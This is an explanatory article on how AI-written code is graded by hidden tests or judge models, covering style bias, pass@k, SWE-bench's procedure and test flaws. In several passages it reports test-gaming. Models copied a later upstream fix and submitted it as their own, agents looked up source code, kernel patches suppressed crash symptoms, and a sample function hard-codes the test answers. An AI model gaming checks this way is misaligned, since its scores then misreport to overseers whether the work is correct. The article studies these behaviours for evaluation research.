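# Grading code with hidden tests or with a judge model, and the style bias of judges

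## The two graders and what each one sees

Automatic code grading means using software to decide whether a program does its task. It matters most for code that AI systems write, because they produce more of it than people have time to check. Most automatic grading uses one of two graders. A *hidden test suite* runs a submitted program against tests that the program's author could not see. A *judge model* is a language model that grades another system's output by reading it.

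Tests run the program on some input and compare the result with the expected one. A judge model reads the program's text, so comments, variable names and formatting can sway its verdict even when they make no difference to what the program does.

### What goes in and what comes out

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which Brand and Denain (2025) examine in detail in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The benchmark's 500 tasks are real bug fixes from twelve open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and it returns a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. It never receives the reference patch, the human-written change that originally resolved the task, or the tests that came with it. The benchmark software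 applies the submitted patch and runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. If they all pass, the task counts as solved.

A test suite produces a list of passes and failures, which most benchmarks reduce to a single yes or no. This is coarse, since two patches that pass the same number of tests get the same score. *SWE-RM* (2025) contrasts this weakness with the finer scale of a judge, and trains a model to give each attempt a continuous score.

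For judge models, He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, give a general definition with four inputs:

- the type of evaluation, such as scoring one answer alone (pointwise) or picking the better of two (pairwise)
- the criteria, for instance correctness or readability
- the code to grade
- optionally, a reference answer.

The judge returns a score, a ranking or a choice, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In rubric grading, the judge marks each item on a checklist of criteria. Many judges work without a reference solution. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gave its judges only the task description and the function, because a person reviewing new code has no finished solution to compare it with. An ordinary judge receives only text, but some researchers also let the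 judge run code, which makes it a hybrid of the two graders.

### Where the graders came from

Researchers at first graded generated code much as they graded machine translation, by measuring how closely its text matched a reference answer, with scores such as BLEU and later CodeBLEU. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that a task can have a huge number of correct solutions that look nothing alike, and they found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. They released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, as some earlier work on code translation had done. Judge models became popular for grading chatbots on open-ended questions that no test can settle. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in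 *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Two months before that paper, *ICE-Score* (2023) had already prompted a language model to rate code for usefulness and functional correctness. Later, He and colleagues found 42 studies of judge models in software engineering, one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Benchmarks for code judges soon appeared too. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), one of these, CodeJudgeBench, compared 26 judges on pairs of answers already known to be good or bad.

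### One task, two programs

Problem 47 in HumanEval asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, by the usual convention, the average of the two middle values if the list has even length. For example, the Python documentation's *statistics* page gives 4.0 as the median of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The two answers below are invented.

Program A is terse and correct:

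```python
def median(l):
    s, n = sorted(l), len(l)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Program B is tidier and wrong:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("median() needs at least one value")
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
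```

Program B has a docstring (the description in triple quotation marks), type hints for its input and output, and a check for empty input. It returns the right answer for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values. Python's standard library has a function, `median_high`, that is designed to do this.

The copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains five tests for this problem. Working through them by hand gives these results:

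| Input list | Expected | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **10** |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 6, 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | **6** |
| 8, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2, 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Python treats 3 and 3.0 as equal, so Program A passes all five. Program B passes three and fails two, which means it fails the problem. The result depends only on the numbers in the table, not on the docstring or type hints.

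A judge model grading Program B would receive the task wording and the code above, but no table. To catch the error, it has to work out that `middle` is 3 for a list of six values and that, because Python counts positions from zero, the function returns the fourth value instead of averaging the third and fourth. The rest of the text is correct. The docstring describes the task accurately, and the check on empty input is sensible, since Python's own `median` also raises an error in that case.

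The task description also contains an error, which can affect a judge model but not the hidden tests. HumanEval's description of the problem includes an example that gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15.0. The correct answer is 8.0, which is what the hidden test expects. The tests don't use the description, but a judge model receives the incorrect example as part of its instructions, and Program A contradicts that example.

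### Two ways to be wrong

A *false acceptance* occurs when a grader passes a program that does not do the task, and a *false rejection* occurs when it fails a program that does. Both graders can make both mistakes on the median problem. If the test suite keeps only its three lists of odd length, it falsely accepts Program B. If a test includes the 15.0 copied from the task description, the suite falsely rejects Program A. A judge model falsely accepts Program B if it overlooks the program's last line, and falsely rejects Program A if it takes the 15.0 as correct.

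Counting these mistakes requires a standard of correctness, which for judge models is usually a test suite. *SWE-Critix* (2026) also uses tests to train a judge, which answers YES or NO about a coding agent's work. The judge gets +1 for a YES when the work passes the tests or a NO when it fails them, and −1 for any other answer. False acceptances and false rejections therefore carry the same penalty. The rule also treats the tests as infallible. If they wrongly pass Program B, the judge gets +1 for accepting it and −1 for spotting the bug. When tests are the standard, a judge's measured error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with those particular tests.

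### Working code and good code

*Style* means any property of code or its accompanying text that can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. Program B would still return 10 for the list of six without its docstring and with `ordered` renamed to `s`. Its empty-input check is not style, because it changes behaviour, though on an input the task never mentions. Given an empty list, Program B stops with a readable message, while Program A stops with an obscure one about an index out of range.

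*Style bias* is a systematic shift in correctness verdicts caused by style. The shift has to favour the same kind of code consistently, so occasional inconsistency does not count. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* that graders which do not run code can be "sensitive to surface-level cues" such as stylistic patterns. If a judge would have caught Program B's error in a bare version of the function but misses it in the documented one, style has wrongly changed the verdict.

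The word "correctness" in that definition matters because people may ask a grader either whether code works or whether it is good, meaning readable, consistent with the rest of the project, and no longer than it needs to be. Style is part of quality but doesn't affect whether code works. A judge that prefers Program B for its clear names and docstring has a reasonable opinion about quality, but the same preference is an error if the question was whether the function returns the median.

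He and colleagues divide the criteria in their 42 studies in much the same way. Functionality covers correct output and the handling of errors and edge cases, while quality covers readability, stylistic consistency, efficiency and several others. Under that scheme, Program B's input check earns credit for functionality even though the program gets half of all list lengths wrong. The software company Cognition uses both kinds of criteria in a benchmark of whether code is fit to merge into a project. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source developers create the tasks from projects they maintain and decide what would be acceptable there. The grading covers correctness, style, the scope of the change and the project's own standards, partly with unit tests and partly with rubrics.

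Using one score for both questions can mislead readers, because they can't tell from the score how the program did on each. If a judge gives Program B eight out of ten "overall", that may be a fair mark for presentation, but anyone who takes it as a sign that the function probably works will be wrong.

### What people use the graders for

The most visible use of these graders is the leaderboard, which ranks AI systems by their benchmark scores. Most coding scores come from tests, though the benchmarks go out of date. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports results on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. Some benchmarks also use judges. *DevBench* (2026) has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate code completions from 0 to 5, separately for relevance and helpfulness. It uses a judge from a different company than any of the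 models under test and hides the models' identities from the judge.

Graders can also choose among candidate patches. A system can attempt the same bug sixteen times and submit only the patch the grader rates best. Raghavendra and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with the open model Qwen3-32B. Picking a patch at random solved 22.6% of the tasks, and picking perfectly, with access to the hidden tests, would have solved 51.4%. Hidden tests aren't available outside a benchmark, so the researchers compared substitutes. Tests written by another AI model raised the share solved to 33.6%, a judge model that rated each patch directly raised it to 37.1%, and a judge with a rubric tailored to the code base raised it to 40.6%. Both judges did better than the tests here, but a model had written those tests, and the hidden tests still determined which patches counted as solved.

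The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *CodeMidas* (2026) bases its scores entirely on running tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) makes unit test results the main reward and adds rubric items about how the agent worked, such as whether it ran the project's existing tests after a fix. Cognition combines tests for correctness with rubrics for quality to train its SWE-1.5 model, and pays experts to look for ways to game both. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a judge to filter out training tasks whose tests give an untrustworthy reward, and finds that faulty tasks are unusually common among those no attempt ever solves.

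Grading errors do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. A benchmark that wrongly accepts Program B overstates one system's score. Repeatedly making the same error in training teaches the model to write more programs like it, and to add docstrings if those were why the grader accepted them.

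## How hidden tests grade code, and why prose cannot change the result

OpenAI selected the tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the larger SWE-bench, whose documented procedure shows how a hidden test suite grades a single submission.

### A test run, step by step

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from pull requests, which are changes a developer proposes to a project. They kept only pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that added or edited tests. The changes to test files in each pull request became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the reference patch.

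The benchmark selects informative tests by running each one on the old code, applying the reference patch, and running it again. A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the old code and passes with the patch, so it checks whether a submission fixes the problem. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times, so it checks whether a submission breaks something that used to work. The benchmark ignores any test that fails with the patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

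OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a well-made task from the algebra library SymPy. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function that reads a formula from text, crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on that text and requires the result to equal 2x/(x−1). The test fails on the old code because it crashes, and passes on any repair that returns the right formula.

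Grading a submission takes six steps:

1. The AI system receives the issue text and the old code, and submits a patch.
2. The grading software resets a copy of the project to its state before the fix, activates an environment with the right Python version and libraries, and installs the project.
3. It adds the hidden tests.
4. It applies the submitted patch. If the patch does not fit, the software tries to repair the patch's formatting and applies it again.
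5. It runs the tests and saves the log.
6. It looks up each required test in the log. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test is there and has passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

If the patch still does not apply, or the test command does not run, the submission scores zero.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies three fields for a submission: the task's ID, the model's name and the patch. There is no field for an explanation. The software uses the model's name to file the results and does not pass it to the tests.

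The clean environment in step 2 keeps one submission from affecting the next and makes results comparable between machines. The current software runs each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment packaged with its own operating system files and libraries. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers: general language tools, the libraries a project needs, and the setup for the individual task. Isolation also protects the grading machine. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox for HumanEval because running unknown, machine-written programs is a security risk.

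### Scoring repeated attempts with pass@k

An AI system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Many benchmarks therefore collect several attempts at each task.

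The usual way to report them is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts every group of k attempts, and C(n−c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups with no working program, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one. The benchmark's score is the average of this last share over all its problems.

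Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the median problem and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3:

- For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30.
- For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.
- For k = 8, the result is exactly 1, because only seven attempts failed and any group of eight must include a success.

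The formula above is unbiased because any k of the n attempts are themselves a fair sample of k attempts. A simpler calculation uses the observed pass rate of 0.3 to get 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or about 0.83. This method gives too low a figure on average because it treats the five attempts as if the same one could come up twice. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 to keep the estimate stable.

The choice of k, the number of attempts per problem, makes a large difference. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and a version with further training solved 77.5% with 100. The 77.5% is the share of problems someone could solve by running the tests on all 100 programs and keeping one that passed.

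### The invariance argument

The claim that prose cannot affect a test result can be written as a short proof. Let a test suite have m tests. Test i runs the program on an input xᵢ and applies a check cᵢ to the result, such as "equals 2.5". Write P(xᵢ) for what program P does on that input. The verdict is then:

V(P) = pass if P(xᵢ) satisfies cᵢ for every i from 1 to m, and fail otherwise.

V(P) depends on the program only through its results P(x₁), …, P(xₘ). If a second program Q gives the same results on all m inputs, every check gives the same answer for both programs, so V(P) = V(Q). This holds even if the programs have different comments, variable names, accompanying explanations or algorithms.

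A judge model instead computes J(task, text, explanation). Two programs that behave identically are still different texts, so the judge receives different inputs and can return different verdicts. A good judge might give both the same verdict, and training might make that more likely, but nothing in how a judge works guarantees it. Finding out how often a given judge treats such programs alike requires measurement.

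The two median programs from the previous section illustrate the argument. Program A is correct, while Program B is better documented but gets lists of even length wrong. Their test suite has two tests. The list 1, 3, 2 should give a median of 2, and the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5.

| Program | Result for [1, 3, 2] | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | Pass |
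| A with B's docstring added | 2.0 | 2.5 | Pass |
| B | 2 | **3** | Fail |
| B without docstring or type hints | 2 | **3** | Fail |
| B with the comment "averages the two middle values" | 2 | **3** | Fail |

The false comment in the last row might mislead a judge model or a person reading quickly, but it does not affect the test results.

The argument only requires programs to behave alike on the test inputs. If the suite contained only the list 1, 3, 2, all five versions would pass. A suite can therefore be unaffected by style and still grade inaccurately. For example, a suite with no tests would pass every program, regardless of its comments.

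### Where the argument stops

The proof treats a program as something that turns inputs into results. Real tests also depend on other features of the code, some of which look like matters of style.

Names are the clearest case. A test for the median problem calls a function named `median`, so Program A would fail if its function were renamed `middle_value`. HumanEval avoids this by giving the function's name in the task. In a large project, though, tests may call functions that the task never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests used a function or class introduced by the reference patch, since nobody could be expected to guess its name, but at least one such task remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker Pylint whose tests import a new function called `get_annotation`.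 The issue does not mention that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails as soon as the tests load. SWE-bench Pro reduces this problem by giving the AI system a description of the interface along with the issue.

Renaming a function that a test calls will make the test fail, while renaming a variable inside the function usually won't affect the result. For this reason, the prompt described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's account of how it runs the benchmark, tells models not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method while sensibly reorganising the code, and its solution would then fail the original tests.

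Exact wording can also matter when the program produces the words. The issue in one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, is that a setting called `copy` has no effect. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the hidden test requires a warning that matches a particular message, which the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The AI system is given neither the discussion nor the message. Text can therefore affect a test result, but only if the running program outputs it or makes it available to other code. In Python this can include a docstring, because a running program can look up its own docstrings, although a test of what a function computes doesn't need to.

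The simple formula also leaves out running time. SWE-bench's software sets a time limit for each task, and a run that exceeds it produces no result, so a correct but very slow program can be left out of the solved count. The outcome therefore depends partly on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points in scores between the most and least generous computing setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. That gap reflects both the agents' working time and grading, and the share due to grading is unknown. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

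Some tests are also *flaky*, a term *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) uses for tests that both pass and fail on the same code version. Two programs that behave alike have the same chance of passing a flaky test, but one may pass and the other fail on a particular run. Even slight flakiness adds up when every test has to pass. If each of the 52 tests in a typical SWE-bench task wrongly failed once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a correct patch would fail about 5% of the time. Flakiness adds noise but not style bias, because it favours no particular way of writing code.

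The test environment causes similar trouble. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its systems, for example when a test needs network access. In a separate account of its Docker setup, Epoch AI also warns that it and others may get different library versions if they build the same environment at different times. According to the SWE-bench guide, the grading software stores results by run name and task, so if someone reuses a run name to submit a new patch for the same task, the software returns the old patch's verdict without running the new one.

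Hidden tests also reflect the preferences of whoever decides what to test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) discusses a task from the web framework Django in which a date field crashes if a user enters an enormous year. The issue is only about stopping the crash, but the hidden test requires the exact result "0-0-0", which was one developer's reasonable choice. A patch that returns the user's original values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. Aggarwal and Hu's two judge models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for having such tests.

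Brand and Denain point out that choosing tasks from accepted pull requests that change the tests strongly favours small, isolated bugs.

These choices can affect some AI systems more than others. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, during the task, recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. A model that can recall a project's history or shares its developers' habits can therefore score higher than one whose solution is equally valid. That advantage comes from what the submitted code does and which names it provides, so a persuasive comment could not make up for a missing parameter.

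### What hiding the tests adds

The invariance argument would hold just as well if everyone could see the tests. Hiding them guards against a different problem, which is a program that fits the tests without doing the task. Here is a third answer to the median problem:

```python
def median(l):
    return {(1, 3, 2): 2, (1, 2, 3, 4): 2.5}[tuple(l)]
```

This program looks up the two test lists in a table and returns the stored answers. It passes the two-test suite above and crashes on every other list. The formula gives it the same verdict as Program A because both programs return the same results on the test inputs. Someone could write it only if they knew those inputs.

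Fitting the tests does not have to be deliberate. Researchers in automatic bug repair have long used the term *overfitting patch* for a patch that passes the available tests but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to Smith and colleagues. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) shows how overfitting can happen when models revise patches in response to visible, AI-written tests. Of 22 patches the researchers checked after revision, 14 failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

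In another version of the experiment, the model could not see the previously visible tests and learned only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches then passed the AI-written tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too, and the rate of overfitting stayed high. A test suite can therefore lose some of its value even when nobody reads it, if a system can keep submitting patches until one passes. It is safest to run the hidden tests once, after the work is finished.

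A model can sometimes find the answer even when the tests are kept out of its instructions. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models working on SWE-bench Verified switched the project to a later version in which developers had already fixed the bug, then submitted the difference as their own patch. The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified closed this loophole in October 2025. Epoch AI also guards against it by removing the project's later history and blocking network access. These measures don't help if a model has already seen the fix in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or specific task wording for at least some tasks.

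### ProgramBench: grading without shared function names

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, removes most of the dependence on names. Each of its 200 tasks gives an AI agent a working program and its user documentation, but not its source code. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP programming language.

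The agent may use any programming language and organise the code in any way. Hidden tests then run the finished program as a user would and compare its printed output, its exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure) and the files it creates with those of the original. The tests cannot call internal functions, because the rebuilt program might not have matching ones. In the nine models' runs, the new program was in the same language as the original only half the time.

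In the notation above, the original program R supplies the expected results, and a rebuilt program P passes test i if P(xᵢ) matches R(xᵢ) in what the test checks. This also limits the role of personal preference. If R prints an oddly worded error message, a test may require the same words, but the agent can find them by running R on the same input. A SWE-bench agent cannot find out this way that a Django test requires "0-0-0".

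Some names remain, such as command-line options, and the agent has to think to try the right inputs. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or command missing from the documentation. They identified five tasks where the output might plausibly depend on implementation details, such as how decimals are rounded, and found no tests that relied on those details.

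An AI agent with access to the original source code wrote the tests. It ran the program on varied inputs, recorded the results as tests, measured how many lines of source code the tests ran, and added more tests to reach the rest. The researchers then removed tests that the original program did not pass consistently and tests that a dummy program could pass. The final benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. A test can run a line without detecting an error in it, so the researchers also flagged weak checks for revision, such as tests that checked only the exit code. This cut the average share of tests that the dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%.

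Tests of behaviour alone cannot distinguish a real reconstruction from a short script that sends every input to the original program and returns its output. An agent could also pass the tests by downloading the original source code. To prevent these shortcuts, Yang and colleagues let agents run the original program but not read its file, deleted any copies of it before grading, and blocked internet access.

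The researchers first allowed internet access and used a panel of nine judges, three copies each of three models, to look for cheating in the record of each agent's actions. For three of the four models tested as agents, the panel flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, often about whether reading a third-party library's code counted as cheating. The researchers decided that blocking internet access was simpler and more reliable.

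None of the nine models in the original May 2026 evaluation passed every test for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the percentage of tests passed as the percentage of the program that works, since one failed test can reveal a basic flaw. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a vendor's account of its own 50-task version, adds that when several tests check the same behaviour, a partial score counts that behaviour several times. Vetto has an interest in presenting the original as flawed, but its arithmetic is right for partial scores. Duplicate tests don't affect whether a program passes every test.

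## When tests get correctness wrong

Hidden tests sometimes accept incorrect code and sometimes reject correct code. Most false acceptances come from *low-coverage test suites*, which leave part of the requested behaviour unchecked. When tests reject correct code, it is mostly because they are *over-strict* and require an implementation detail the task never stated. Researchers have measured both errors on the main coding benchmarks, and carelessly fixing one can cause the other.

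### False acceptance

Program B, the median function that gets lists of even length wrong, fares as follows against three small test suites:

| Test suite | Lines of Program B that run | Verdict on Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Three lists of odd length | All except the empty-input error | Pass |
| The same three, plus a check that an empty list raises an error | All | Pass |
| Three lists of odd length, plus the list 6, 5 | All except the empty-input error | **Fail** |

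The suite in the middle row runs every line of the program and still accepts it. The faulty line works for half of all list lengths, so a test can run it without exposing the mistake.

Tests can also reach the right case but check the result too loosely. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) looked at 2,609 methods whose tests exercised every outcome of every branch. In 867 of them (33.2%), at least one outcome had an effect that no test checked. One method, which builds a text description of a command-line option, has eight branch outcomes. Its tests run all eight but check only that the description exists and how it begins, which leaves the effects of seven unchecked.

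Early code benchmarks were especially likely to accept wrong code because they had few tests. In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find errors that HumanEval's tests missed. EvalPlus gets some inputs from a language model, alters them automatically to make many more, and runs a correct solution on them to get the expected results. The extended benchmark has about 80 times as many tests as the original. Models' scores fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it.

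The median problem shows why more tests help. Suppose random lists are equally likely to have odd or even length, and the two middle values of an even-length list always differ. Program B then has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each test and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten.

Generating tests in bulk is harder for a bug fix in a large project, but researchers can compare a submitted patch with the reference patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for 877 patches from three AI systems, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts. When the researchers ran all the available developer tests, 68 of the patches failed. They then generated new tests to look for inputs on which a patch and its reference behaved differently, and found such inputs for 260 patches, including 45 of the 68 that had failed the developer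 tests.

A difference in behaviour is not always an error. The task may leave the right result unclear, or the reference patch may have introduced the behaviour incidentally. The researchers therefore examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. From this they estimated that 11.0% of the test-passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' scores by 6.4 percentage points. The estimate can be roughly reconstructed by applying the share of wrong patches in the sample to all 260, then adding the 23 that failed developer tests without showing a difference:

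(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 0.11

This treats every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

A more aggressive search finds more errors. *SWE-ABS* adds tests for code that the original suite never reached, then creates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, these tests reject about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error:

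- 46 had the wrong logic and worked only on the cases in the original tests
- 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones
- 13 confused types of data, such as text and numbers
- 12 failed at boundaries, such as empty input.

Some of those rejections could be mistakes, because a newly written test can also be too strict. These figures cover only whether the patches work. Maintainers apply a broader standard, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that they would reject roughly half of test-passing patches.

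### Stopping a crash without fixing its cause

False acceptance is a particular danger when a test checks only whether a symptom has gone away. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an automated tool had found by feeding the kernel unusual inputs. Each bug came with a crash report and a program that triggers the crash. To grade a patch, they ran that program 25 times on the patched kernel, because many kernel crashes happen only some of the time.

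An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the kernel developers' fix. A judge model decided by a majority of nine votes whether two patches matched, which required them to have the same structure and logic apart from variable names. A correct fix written differently would not match, so the true share of valid patches is between 20% and 74%. The 20% figure is itself approximate, because the judge agreed with people's verdicts about 90% of the time when Huang and colleagues tested it on patches for 79 bugs.

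The researchers describe three common kinds of patch that stop the crash without repairing the bug. Some return early from a function, so the kernel never reaches the point where it crashed. Others replace a bad value with a valid one and continue silently when they should report an error. The third kind handles the crash but leaves related data or error handling in an inconsistent state.

When an agent using Gemini 3 Pro could test its own patches against the crash, the average share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developer's barely moved, from 15.0% to 15.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to patches that suppressed the symptom without fixing the bug, though some of the additional patches may be correct repairs that differ from the developer's.

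When the researchers also told the agent which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69%) but produced slightly more matching patches (17%). A better repair process therefore scored worse on the crash test.

Models sometimes write code that fits the tests and not the task. *Building to the Test* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports results from SpecBench, a set of 30 systems-programming tasks. Agents can see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combine those features as a user would. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. That gap includes honest mistakes, since features are harder to combine than to build separately. Tailoring code to the tests seems rare on short problems. *The Best Programming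 Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) let agents see the tests for competition-style problems and found only two solutions tailored to a test across all the languages and models it tried.

Tests that agents write are a poor substitute for hidden ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents develop features over several stages. Submissions that passed their agent's own final tests passed an average of 52.9% of the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 47.9% for submissions that failed their agent's tests.

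### False rejection on SWE-bench Verified

False rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test suite has low coverage, but when a patch fails, someone has to interpret the task description to decide whether the patch is wrong.

OpenAI took on this work in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It ran its model o3 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a separate team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

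| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce specific implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check additional features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The `get_annotation` task from the previous section is in the top row. The second row includes a task from SymPy whose reference patch resolved three separate issues with one function. The hidden tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

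The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which are 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct work cause such failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common in this group than elsewhere. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum for the benchmark because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Even a task that o3 solved every time can have an over-strict test, if the model happens to make the choice the test requires.

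Aggarwal and Hu's two judge models flagged 23% of all 500 tasks. Each judge read the task description and the fail-to-pass tests, then assessed whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks with known answers, they flagged 89% of those that earlier reviewers had found over-strict and 4% of those that were fine. These were clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

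The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested that possibility by running code:

1. They collected 2,186 patches from those submissions that had failed fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks but had broken nothing else.
2. They asked a model to loosen the tests, changing only requirements that the task left open.
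3. They kept the loosened tests only if the unrepaired code still failed them, the reference patch passed, and patches that had previously solved the task still did.
4. They ran the 2,186 failed patches again.

This time, 61% passed. Loosening even a fair test will let some patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged. When the model could decline to loosen a test, it changed none of them. When it had to loosen something, 29% of the previously failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

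The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how many of those patches were correct. One set of loosened tests, for Pylint, accepts any absolute path that includes the program's name, even a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not a fully independent check of that model's opinion. Still, the large difference between the flagged and unflagged tasks is good evidence that many of the original rejections were wrong.

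### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first looked at the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this process identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the results as about 30%. It sorted the flaws into four main categories:

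- over-strict tests
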